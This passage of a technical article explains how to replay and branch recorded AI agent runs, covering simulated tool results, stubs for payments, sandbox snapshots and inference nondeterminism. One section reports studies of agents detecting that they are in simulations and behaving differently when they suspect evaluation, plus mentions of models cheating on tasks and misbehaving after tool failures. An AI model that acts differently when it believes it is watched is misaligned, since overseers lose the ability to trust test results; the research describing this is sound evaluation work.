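Agents often make different tool calls even when nothing has changed between runs. In one of Khatchadourian's experiments, agents examined faulty financial data and decided whether to repair it, quarantine it or escalate it to a person. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of 50 cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On 44% of the cases, at least one trial used a tool that another did not, so a record of one trial could lack a result that the next one needed. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, repeated its sequence on 94% of cases, even though it had eight trials per case and so more chances to vary. These figures compare only tool names and leave out any differences in the arguments.

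The simplest rule is to stop the replay when a call has no saved result. NovaFabric does this by default, and also ends the replay if a saved result remains unused at the end. This keeps invented information out of the replay, but it discards the continuations in which the change had the largest effect on the agent. For example, if 100 continuations were run under the current policy, 40 might request a delivery note that has no saved result, and 30 of those would end in the right refund if the agent received it. Of the 60 that never request it, 24 end in the right refund. The true success rate is 54%, but an investigator who drops the stopped runs would report 40%, and one who counts them as failures would report 24%.

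Returning an error keeps the run going. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution* similarly gives each tool a default reply for calls that match nothing. That is reasonable in a benchmark where an unmatched call is probably a mistake, but requesting the delivery note is sensible. The agent will also treat the error as information about the world. If it reads "not found", it may conclude that the parcel never arrived and refund the full price. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) also reports that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. The investigator may therefore end up measuring how the agent copes with an outage.

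Another option is to reuse the nearest saved result. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests travel-planning agents offline with more than 250,000 saved tool results and falls back on retrieval when a request isn't among them. With that many records, the result of a similar hotel search may be close enough. The refund run has only five tool results, and the nearest to a delivery note is the order lookup, which gives the purchase date. An agent that mistook this for the delivery date would be reasoning from the wrong date. Reuse also tends to make the replay resemble the original run, because the agent keeps getting the same information.

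### Simulating the missing result

A language model can also generate the tool result. Two 2024 systems, ToolEmu and StableToolBench, helped establish this use of models. Several groups have since measured how closely simulated results match those of real tools, and their findings depend heavily on what the simulator has to get right.

Models follow a tool's rules well when they know its starting state. In *SynthTools* (2025), a model imitated 20 tools from an existing benchmark, starting from the same state as the originals, and matched them on 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches came from the order of a tool's checks, such as whether it verifies the user's login before or after the arguments.

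Documentation alone is a poor basis for a simulator. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two simulators with 50 recorded calls to tools from the workplace app Lark, half of which had succeeded. They reconstructed the exact state before each call so that missing data would not count against either simulator. The simulator that used only the documentation correctly predicted whether a call would succeed in 58% of cases, little better than chance, and rejected 13 of the 25 calls that the real tools had accepted. The other was a program that a model wrote from many real calls, some deliberately invalid, and their responses. It was right in 94% of cases. A shop could build such a simulator for its own refund system if it can still send test calls to the real system.

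Models have more trouble predicting the facts in a tool output. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), models predicted 2,170 real tool outputs, and another model scored each prediction against the original for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The best model, which the team had trained for this purpose, averaged 58.71 out of 100. On web search, the best score was 37.82, and factuality was the weakest of the five criteria. The scoring was lenient about details that a simulator could not infer, such as the exact version of an installed program. Newer models may do better, but even a much more capable model could not work out when a particular parcel arrived.

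The largest of these studies, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measures realism instead. It used about 120,000 recorded runs of OpenAI's coding agent to simulate how a newer model would behave. A second model was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when the simulator also had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. The simulator can use the original run to return the recorded result for an identical call and to interpolate for similar calls. The researchers found the original run less useful when the new model took a substantially different path.

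A realistic output can still be false, and the refund agent's replay could turn on a delivery date that the simulator made up. If the invented delivery note is dated two days after the purchase, the return is late and the right refund is 60 euros, but if it is dated five weeks after, the return is on time and the full 240 euros may be correct. A simulator given the original run might even be biased towards a date that justifies the refund the agent made. If nobody can find the true date, the investigator can at least repeat the replay with several plausible dates and report whether the conclusion changes.

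### Calling the live tool

In this case, the carrier probably still has the delivery note, and the note is unlikely to have changed, so fetching it is better than any simulation. In its permissive mode, NovaFabric can send an unmatched tool call to the real tool if the operator has approved that kind of side effect. Approving a document read is much safer than approving a payment.

Many lookups return the current state. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a system that repairs a program and then re-runs it. During the re-run, the system sends every read request to the live service and returns saved results for changes it has already made. This is sensible a few moments after the first attempt, but not weeks later, when the order lookup would already show the refund.

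Live calls can also hide the effect of the change. Suppose the shop has removed the outdated policy from its search index since the incident. The investigator also runs continuations that start with the outdated policy, to find out how often the agent recovers unaided. If the agent searches again in one of these, the live tool returns the current policy and the agent may well pay 60 euros. The two groups then have similar success rates, and the outdated policy looks harmless. Saving a copy of the search index at the time of the failure would prevent this. Without that copy, the investigator should use the same rule for unmatched calls in both groups and log whether each result was recorded, simulated or live, so readers can see how many successes depended on information from after the failure.

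## Stubbing actions that change the world

Fetching a delivery note from the live carrier does little harm, but issuing a live refund costs money. If the refund agent reads the current policy and pays 60 euros through the shop's real payment service, the customer receives 60 euros on top of the 240 from the original run. A hundred such continuations would pay out 6,000 euros and could send a hundred emails. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) rules out live production tools for large tests partly because they could alter real customers' data. Such tools also limit how many requests a client may send and often have no isolated version for testing.

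The replay therefore needs stubs, which return a result for a tool call without performing its effect in the world. The investigator has to decide which calls need a stub and what each stub should return.

### Which calls need a stub

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes, which it adapts from research on long-running database transactions. In the shop, they could look like this:

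| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Look up an order |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Change a ticket's status |
| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Book a courier, who can be cancelled for a small fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Email the customer |

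*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change, so an undo command alone is not enough. Sending an email fails the third condition. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) classes email as destructive because the recipients have read the message, even though sending it only adds a message to the mailbox. The 240-euro refund is harder to classify, since the shop can probably recover the money only if the customer cooperates. Waghmare and Sufi have a fifth class, "hard to recover", for actions like this.

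A company can use such classes to decide what a working agent may do without approval. An investigator should be stricter and stub reversible actions on live systems too, because undoing them can destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the saved copy of a file erased a later edit by someone else in all eight cases. Dropping a database table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but also deleted a row added in the meantime.

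Some calls that look read-only have side effects. Opening a customer's message may mark it as read, so the employee who should answer it overlooks it. A paid address lookup counts against a quota, and a hundred continuations could leave none for the shop's working agent. A database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that writes data. Fetching a web page can disclose a customer's details if the agent puts them in the URL.

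Labels on tools are an unreliable guide to whether the tools change the world. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, but its guidance is not to rely on the mark unless its source is trustworthy. Waghmare and Sufi compared these marks with their own classification of 481 tools. They put twelve tools marked read-only in a different class, ten of them in the irreversible class. But their classification is a draft, and a reviewer who worked with AI suggestions agreed with it on just 75 of 148 tools. One of those suggestions called a browser tool read-only because the AI had missed its option to save results to a file. An investigator who is in doubt can run the tool on a copy of the environment and compare the state before and after.

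### What to return instead

Suppose the agent has read the current policy and requests a refund of 60 euros. The investigator can handle the call in at least five ways:

| Method | What the agent sees next | What the investigator can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Return the recorded receipt | A confirmation of 240 euros | The requested amount, but nothing the agent does after reading the wrong receipt |
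| Return a generic success | "Success", with no amount | The requested amount, but not whether the real tool would have accepted it |
| Apply the refund to a disposable copy | A confirmation of 60 euros, and later lookups that agree with it | The whole outcome, if the copy behaves like the real service |
| Validate the request without committing it | A message that the request is valid, or an error | Whether the tool would have accepted the refund, but not the later steps |
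| Halt the replay | Nothing | The first refund request only |

The recorded receipt works well when the agent repeats the original call exactly, as it often will in continuations that keep the outdated policy. But both groups of continuations should follow the same rule, so it is better to use one stub throughout.

*PRISM* (2026), a system for testing customer-service agents, returns a fixed response for each tool name. That is adequate for testing the agent's instructions rather than its tools, but in a replay it hides cases where the real tool would have rejected the call. For example, the real refund tool might reject a refund for an order that another employee is reviewing, and the agent would then have to do something else.

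The most complete solution is to run the actions in a disposable copy of the system, and Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox for destructive tools. The copy must have no outgoing connections, because a copied order system that can reach the real email server will still email the customer. *CUA-Gym* (2026) avoids this by replacing outgoing network calls in its mock web applications with changes to local data. For functions that depend on outside services, such as payment processing, it supplies a stub with fixed behaviour.

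If the real tool offers a preview mode, the stub can use it to validate a request without committing it. But an agent that reads "this refund is valid" will probably make a second call to issue the refund. To avoid this, the stub can return an ordinary confirmation after the check.

Halting is the safest choice and may be enough if you only need to know which amount the agent would request first. But it cannot show whether the agent would have paid twice or told the customer the wrong amount.

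### When the next lookup contradicts the stub

A stub can cause a failure that would not have happened with the real tools. Suppose the refund stub confirms any amount, while order lookups still return the result saved at step 3, when the agent had not yet paid. A careful agent might check the order after paying:

| Action | Stub without memory | Stub with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 60 euros | Confirmed | Confirmed |
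| Look up the order again | No refund | 60 euros refunded |
| Next action | Refunds 60 euros again | Emails the customer |
| Total refund | 120 euros, so y = 0 | 60 euros, so y = 1 |

The first stub lacks read-after-write consistency, the guarantee that a read following a write reflects that write. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out the same fault in an earlier system that generates training data for agents and stores only one response per call.

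The error remains when two groups of continuations are compared. In the earlier invented figures, the agent paid the right amount in 70% of runs with the current policy and 20% with the outdated one. If a fifth of the agents that paid correctly then checked the order and paid again, the rates would fall to 56% and 16%. The apparent benefit of the current policy would shrink from 50 to 40 percentage points, because the second payments would turn only successful runs into failures.

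A stateful stub fixes this by keeping a ledger of the effects it has confirmed:

1. Each continuation starts with an empty ledger.
2. When the agent requests a refund, the stub applies the real tool's checks, such as whether the amount exceeds what the customer paid. If a check fails, it returns the real tool's error.
3. Otherwise, it adds the order and amount to the ledger and returns a confirmation for that amount.
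4. When the agent looks up an order, the stub takes the saved result and updates the refund field.

If r₀ is the amount already refunded at the branch point, and x₁, …, xₘ are the refunds for that order in the ledger, the lookup should show

r = r₀ + x₁ + … + xₘ

Other lookups that depend on the payment, such as the account balance, need the same treatment. Emptying the ledger between continuations keeps a refund in one from appearing in the next. Khatchadourian also advises resetting simulated state between attempts.

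*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) states the underlying rule that a fact belongs in the simulated state only if it was there at the start or a tool call with write authority created it. The stub also has to check its ledger before it looks for a matching saved result. The simulator instructions in *Close the Loop* (2025) make later reads reflect an earlier deletion, but they give priority to a saved result that matches the call exactly. In the refund run, the second order lookup exactly matches the first, so a simulator that followed this priority literally would again return "no refund".

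It is safer to keep the ledger in ordinary code than in a language model's prompt. In one example, *EnvSimBench* (2026) gave models the full state of a task manager, in which a task was in progress, and asked them to predict the effect of marking it complete. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted no change, and two other models invented reasons for the call to fail.

A ledger can also be unrealistic if it shows every update immediately. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) notes that many real services show an update only after a delay. If the original agent paid twice because the order page was out of date, a stub that updates immediately would remove the cause of the failure in every continuation. In that case the stub should reproduce the delay.

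### Repeated effects after a restore

Working agents have a similar problem. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that a run can continue after a crash, but restoring a checkpoint does not undo a payment at a bank. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated bank. An agent made a transfer, a later tool crashed the agent, and the framework restored it to a point before the transfer. The agent paid again in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

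Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, continue interrupted runs. After Khan forcibly stopped the program, LangGraph repeated work it had recorded as complete. CrewAI repeated completed steps despite a promise in its documentation that it would not.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request. The service stores the label, and if a second request arrives with the same one, it returns the first response without acting again. A payment program that never received its confirmation can then safely retry.

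This depends on the retry carrying the same key. Zheng and colleagues' bank checked for repeated labels, but the restored agent wrote a new one each time, so it is better for the harness to compute the key. Mansoor and colleagues derive it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. Their program also checks whether an uncertain action has already taken effect before retrying it. At the highest simulated fault rate, their method reduced the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20% on a task of sending a welcome message, with 25 runs per method. A separate comparison suggests that the check accounted for most of the improvement.

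Idempotency keys offer little protection in a counterfactual replay. If the key is computed from the request's contents, a refund of 60 euros would get a different key from one of 240, and the service would pay it. Even an identical refund would get a new key if the replay took place weeks later, in another time window. If a hundred continuations did share a key, the first would trigger a payment and the other 99 would receive its receipt. Khan's proposed standard for resuming runs allows each branch a user requests to have its own effects, so even a framework that met the standard could pay once per continuation.

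Zheng and colleagues propose a system, not yet built, that compares each call after a restore with a log of earlier effects. If the call means the same as a logged one, the agent receives the recorded response. If it differs, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch. Investigators are interested in the calls that differ, so those should go to the stub rather than be blocked.

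Other systems try to reverse effects or delay them. *POLAR* (2026) describes two that reverse them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS has an "undo agent" that works back through a list of executed actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs, since the model may get either wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensation is difficult when several agents act at once. Rollback of any kind is still rare in this literature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found it in only 27 of 435 works.

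Delaying external effects suits a replay better. *Cordon* (2026) can roll back an agent's local changes but holds messages and other external effects until the whole transaction commits. An investigator could let a continuation finish without committing it. The agent's lookups would still have to include any pending refund, or the agent might pay it twice.

### Whether agents notice

An agent that reads the receipt number "TEST-0001" may conclude that no money is at stake. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked to kill?* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated habitat with a human crew recognised the simulation from similar clues: equipment readings of zero, timestamps that counted from the start of the run, and placeholder names. After the simulator was corrected, the agents stopped mentioning the simulation in their reports, though they may still have suspected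 it.

The evidence that such suspicions change behaviour is mixed. OpenAI states that awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of some alignment tests. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation and in 39% of the others. Two other open models showed the same tendency. This is a correlation, however, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected that the "correct" response was to refuse but carried out the instruction anyway.

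Anthropic found that giving an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised its scenarios' realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the tested models cheated on their tasks.

Most of a replay's history is real, which may make the model less likely to suspect a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a model asked to spot evaluations flagged at least 98.9% of conventional test runs but only 5.38% of real conversations. When the last reply in a real conversation was regenerated, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. But these were ChatGPT conversations, not runs with stubbed payments. Realism also cannot remove suspicion entirely. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report on agents that repeatedly reasoned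 they might be in a simulation while acting on the real internet.

None of these studies compares agents that noticed a stubbed payment with agents that did not, so we don't know how much noticing affects a refund replay. The investigator can at least give stubbed receipts the real format and a plausible timestamp, search the agent's visible reasoning for remarks about tests, and report how often such remarks occur in each group of continuations.

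## Restoring an intermediate state and branching from it

A stub can imitate a payment service because a refund changes little more than one number in later lookups. But after 40 steps, a coding agent may have edited dozens of files, installed packages and left a web server running, and a stub can't reproduce all of that. To continue such a run from step 41, the investigator has to restore the environment to its state after step 40.

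### What an executable state contains

Pakhomov and Nijkamp use the term executable state for what the investigator has to restore. At step k, it combines the environment state eₖ with the process state pₖ:

xₖ = (eₖ, pₖ)

Files and database rows are the obvious part of xₖ. Other parts are easy to leave out:

| Omitted part | Possible effect on the refund run |
|---|---|
| Position in a random stream | A simulated refund tool with random faults times out in the replay but not in the original run |
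| Clock | The headphones appear to be months old |
| Open connection | The login to the order system has expired, so the lookup returns an error |
| Cache | The search tool ignores the restored index and returns a page it loaded earlier |
| Background job | A job that should close the ticket after the refund never runs, or runs twice |
| Position in a paged list | A request for the next page of orders returns the first page again |

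Such omissions often produce no error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, the restore had no effect because the benchmark still had the old databases open in memory. They noticed only because they compared a hash of the restored data with a hash of the original. They also found that runs resumed from snapshots with identical hashes could diverge if the snapshots didn't record the position of a random stream.

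*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that files and processes have to be restored from the same moment. If the investigator restores only the files, a running program still has contents in memory that are no longer on disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that changed after its state was saved.

### Three ways to reach the branch point

One option is to start from the initial state and re-execute the recorded actions, without the model, up to the branch point. This needs only the initial state and a good log. Min and colleagues rebuilt their 590 AppWorld states this way. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Min's group checked a hash of the instructions for rebuilding each state but not of the state itself, so nobody knows how often the rebuilt states matched the originals. A command can easily give a different result the second time, for example if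 it installs the newest version of a package. Re-execution also repeats any effects on outside systems, so the refund tool still needs a stub.

Restoring a snapshot avoids both problems, but only for what the snapshot contains. It may cover a container (a group of processes with its own view of the files), a whole virtual machine or a database. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the container removes the report but doesn't undo the changes to the database. Someone must also have set up the working agent to save a snapshot before anything went wrong.

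Reloading only the conversation is the least resource-intensive method. It is enough if nothing in the environment has changed since the branch point, or if every later tool call can be handled with saved results or stubs. Dong and colleagues note that early agents, which only answered questions about text, could backtrack just by shortening the prompt.

For the refund agent, this method fails once the refund has been paid. Suppose the investigator connects the replay to a test copy of the payment service made after the incident, and reloads the conversation to just before step 4 with the current policy in it. The agent correctly requests a refund of 60 euros, but the test copy rejects the request because the customer has already received the full 240 euros. In the control arm, which keeps the outdated policy, the agent requests 240 euros and the test copy rejects that too. Every continuation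 fails, so the policy appears to make no difference. The investigator can fix this by resetting the order to its state before the payment, or by using the stub with r₀ = 0. For a branch at step 5, r₀ should be 240.

### Checkpoints in agent frameworks

Several agent frameworks can return a run to an earlier point, but most of them save much less than an executable state. LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of nodes, such as one that calls the model and another that runs tools, and saves checkpoints as it moves through the graph. Its documentation describes two forms of "time travel". A replay resumes from an old checkpoint, and a fork changes the saved state before resuming. In both cases, LangGraph skips the nodes before the checkpoint, because it already has their results, and executes the later nodes again, including any model calls, API requests and pauses for human input. A LangGraph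 "replay" therefore differs from Chronicle's full replay, which returns a saved output for every call.

To test the current policy, the developer would pick the checkpoint after the search and use the `update_state` function to replace the policy text. LangGraph treats the new text as the output of the search node and continues with the next node. The original history stays intact, and according to LangChain's server guide, every such resumption creates a new fork. The order lookup and the refund then run live unless the developer has stubbed them. Dong and colleagues point out that LangGraph saves only the agent's logical state and cannot undo changes that commands made to the operating system.

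Some branch points may not exist, because when one graph contains another, LangGraph by default saves a single checkpoint for the whole inner graph. A shop that runs the refund agent as an inner graph of a larger customer-service system could restart the agent from the beginning, but not from between steps 2 and 3 unless the developers had given the inner graph its own checkpoints before the failure.

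LangChain's documentation says that time travel repeats each pause for human approval and waits for a new answer. But Khan found that if a program sends a second answer to a pause that already has one, LangGraph 1.2.9 stores the new answer and never uses it. This happened in all 40 trials with each live model. An investigator testing what would have happened if a supervisor had refused the refund could therefore be looking at another approved run, and should confirm that the refusal reached the agent.

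*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney et al., 2025) describes AGDebugger, a research tool for teams of agents that send each other messages. AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message. When a user edits an old message, it restores the states saved before that message and starts a new session from there. How complete the restore is depends on the functions each agent's developer writes to save and load its state. For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger saves the address and the visible part of the page, but not the scripts running on the page or the state of the remote site. Epperson and colleagues call this "good enough" because the agent looks at the page again before it continues. It may not be good enough for counterfactual replay, because losing a half-completed form, for example, adds another difference from the original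 run.

In a study by Epperson and colleagues, eight people each had 30 minutes to correct a failed run by editing messages. They rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, but only two got the agents to the right answer. Those two successes are weak evidence that the edits helped, because the agents might also have succeeded on an unedited retry. Epperson and colleagues list determining whether an edit had any effect as an open problem.

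### How quickly a sandbox can save and restore

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's commands run. Most recent work on saving and restoring sandboxes aims to train agents or to let them try several actions and keep the best, but an investigator can use the same systems.

DeltaBox relies on little changing from one step to the next. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues examined, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty writable layer on top. To restore them, it switches back to the old layers. To save the process, it makes a frozen copy that shares memory with the original until one of them writes to it. To restore the process, it makes a new copy of the frozen one. DeltaBox saves both the files and the process between actions, so that files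 and memory match.

Dong and colleagues compared it with two systems that snapshot whole virtual machines, E2B and CubeSandbox, and with re-execution. All of them replayed recorded searches by a coding agent:

| Method | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying the files and re-executing the actions | 313 ms, once per run | 14.2 s |

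If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen copy to free memory, it restores the process from a saved image instead, which takes 9.29 ms. DeltaBox cannot undo changes to remote services.

For an investigator, the time to save probably matters more than the time to restore. Restoring 300 continuations at 14.2 seconds each takes 71 minutes, which is tolerable for a one-off investigation. But the agent has to save snapshots during the original run, before anyone knows that it will fail, and few companies would accept a one-second pause after every step. DeltaBox saves while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, so saving adds no delay.

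Saving and restoring state takes longer for large programs. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a chip-design program that held 5 gigabytes in memory. Saving its state, starting a second copy and loading the state took 86.5 seconds, whereas the paper's method, which copies the running container, took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the time fell from 185.7 to 3.0 seconds. The copies share any memory that none of them has changed, so six branches of the larger design needed 40.9 gigabytes instead of 62.4, even after they had diverged. The method doesn't require administrator rights.

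*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a more thorough but heavier approach for agents that operate a desktop. It saves a virtual machine's processor, memory, device and disk state and gives each branch its own copy, so branches cannot affect each other through shared files or memory.

Unusually, Planarian also covers remote services. Its prototype passes database requests through a proxy that records the old values of any rows the agent changes and the keys of any rows it adds. To go back, Planarian reverses the changes, latest first, and restores the local snapshot. On 50 database tasks, these steps added 3% to the completion time.

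Two of Planarian's design choices make it awkward for counterfactual replay. First, it returns a remote database to an earlier state by reversing changes, but two branches cannot use the same database at once without interfering with each other. Planarian therefore blocks a new branch from using the database unless the database can create branches itself. Some can, though *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) found that those built for fast queries were 25 to 1,500 times slower at creating a branch. Second, Planarian leaves the failed attempt in the agent's context and adds a note on how earlier attempts ended. This helps an agent recover from a mistake, but a refund agent that had read such a note would know that paying 240 euros was wrong, so the investigator has to restore the agent's history as well as its environment.

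### A tree of continuations

Once an investigator can return to any step, the replays form a tree. The recorded run is the trunk, and each branch point can have several branches:

```
1  Read the ticket
2  Search for the refund policy
   ├── outdated policy, as recorded (control arm)
   ├── current policy
   ├── outdated policy with its expiry date
   └── no results
3  Look up the order
   ├── history unchanged (control arm)
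   └── current policy in place of the outdated one
4  Refund 240 euros
```

Trying several altered observations at one point helps narrow down what was wrong with the original. If adding the expiry date works as well as supplying the current policy, the agent could have avoided the mistake if the search tool had displayed dates. Making the same alteration at several points shows how late a correction can come and still work. If the current policy prevents the overpayment when it arrives at step 2 but rarely does when it replaces the old text after step 3, the agent may have largely settled on a full refund by then. Each branch point needs its own control arm, because the agent's chance of recovering without help can change during the run. Each continuation also needs its own copy of the environment.

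The tree soon becomes expensive. The number of continuations is steps × alternatives × repeats. For a 60-step run with three altered observations at each step and ten repeats of each, that is 1,800 continuations, and the control arms add another 600. A continuation that branches after step k also has to run the remaining steps. If continuations are about as long as the original run, T steps with A alternatives and R repeats take

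R(A + 1) × T(T − 1)/2

model calls. Here that comes to 70,800, compared with 60 in the original run, and a run twice as long would need about four times as many. Snapshots save the investigator from re-executing about 73,000 recorded tool calls to reach the branch points, but they don't reduce the number of model calls.

A coarse first pass takes far fewer model calls. Running only the control arm from steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with ten repeats each, takes 1,500. If the agent recovers in half of the continuations from step 20 and almost none from step 30, it makes sense to use the remaining calls on the steps in between. The coarse pass could miss a mistake that the agent made and corrected between two of the chosen steps, but such a mistake is less likely to explain the failure.

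### Choosing where to replay

Another way to save money is to predict which steps matter before replaying any of them. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, turn a log into a graph of messages, tool calls and memory writes. They compute 13 features of each event, such as how central it is in the graph and how uncertain the agent seemed. A small model then uses these features to rank the events by their likely effect. They trained and tested the model on 163,815 events whose effects they had estimated by removing each event and replaying the rest.

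The main measure is the share of the five most influential events that a method includes in its own top five. In one comparison, random choice scored 0.45 and picking the last five events scored 0.29, which suggests that the last events in a log are less likely than others to be influential. A simple weighted sum of the features scored 0.73 without any replays, and a method averaging 11.8 replays per log scored 0.91. In a separate evaluation on unfamiliar kinds of logs, a better model with the same features scored 0.93. The two evaluations seem to average their results differently, so these scores don't show that prediction is more accurate than replay. For example, ranking events by centrality alone scored 0.65 in the first evaluation and 0.74 in another part of the second.

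The scores may also be too optimistic for a case like the refund run. Most of the logs were converted from question-answering, summarisation and coding datasets, the replays were deterministic, and the only change was removing an event. Cha and colleagues also tested a reduced version on 184 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive step. Its first choice was correct in 37% of the shorter runs, which averaged 9 steps, and in 24% of the longer ones, which averaged 52. Choosing at random would have been correct in 14% and 5%. For a 60-step run, this kind of ranking is a reasonable guide to which steps to replay first, but its first choice will probably be wrong.

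*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) takes the cost of each replay into account. It replays decision i with probability

qᵢ = √(wᵢ / (η cᵢ))

where cᵢ is the cost of the replay and wᵢ is large if the decision's effect is hard to predict and matters for training the agent. The constant η keeps the expected total within the budget. The rule caps qᵢ at 1 and also sets a minimum, so that no decision is ruled out entirely. An investigator could use the uncertainty about a step's effect as wᵢ. In the 60-step run, a continuation from step 4 has 56 steps left and one from step 53 has 7, so it costs eight times as much. With equal wᵢ, the rule would replay step 53 about 2.8 times as often. The minimum therefore matters, because an early misleading tool result can be decisive and is also the most expensive to test.

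The investigator must also choose between more branch points and more repeats at each. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses branches to train coding agents, reports that sampling two alternatives instead of one at each of four decision points doubled the number of branches and improved the signal-to-noise ratio of the estimated effects by 21%. This was less than the roughly 41% expected if chance in the sampled alternatives had been the only source of noise.

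An agent may have little chance of success even from a well-chosen branch point. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compared branching from promising snapshots with starting again, on five command-line tasks with five attempts at each and the same token budget. Branching succeeded in 6 of the 25 attempts, fewer than starting again, because useful midpoints were too rare. On one task, though, branching rescued 67% of failed runs in a follow-up test, while starting again succeeded 38% of the time. An investigator who finds no alteration that helps may therefore have branched too late for the run to recover, and should try an earlier step before concluding that the tool results were harmless.

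## How a replay drifts from the original run

An investigator restores the refund run to step 2, returns the current policy, and sees the agent pay 60 euros. The policy may not have been the only thing that was different this time. Drift is any difference between the original run's conditions and the replay's that the investigator did not intend. It has five main sources:

| Source | What could happen in the refund replay |
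|---|---|
| Sampling and hosted inference | The model reads the same text but writes a different amount |
| Model version | The provider has put a newer model behind the same name |
| External data | The carrier has corrected the delivery date |
| Time | A holiday rule that extended the return period has lapsed |
| Unsaved process state | A simulated refund tool times out on a different call |

Up to the branch point, the agent's history comes from the record, so none of these sources of drift can alter it. After that, the model and any live tools run under the conditions at the time of the replay. Unsaved process state is especially easy to miss because it builds up before the branch point but has no visible effect until after it.

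### Why temperature zero is not enough

On a provider's servers, a model often gives different replies to the same text, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the token with the highest score.

A replay can drift from the original run because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A model's scores come from many long sums, and if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can determine which one is selected.

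Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the changing order to batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. It rejects the common explanation that the many processors on a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the effect of batch size. To add four numbers for a single request, the chip may split the work between two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to give each processor whole requests, and the same sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a customer can neither see nor control.

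Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

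In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on a small Llama model one at a time, then again in batches of varying size. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But after the first differing token, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

An agent writes far more text over a long run than one of these replies contains, so it has more chances to diverge. Many differences will be harmless, like the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace or a changed word in the refund run's final email. But a different word in a search query could change which page the tool returns, and then everything after it.

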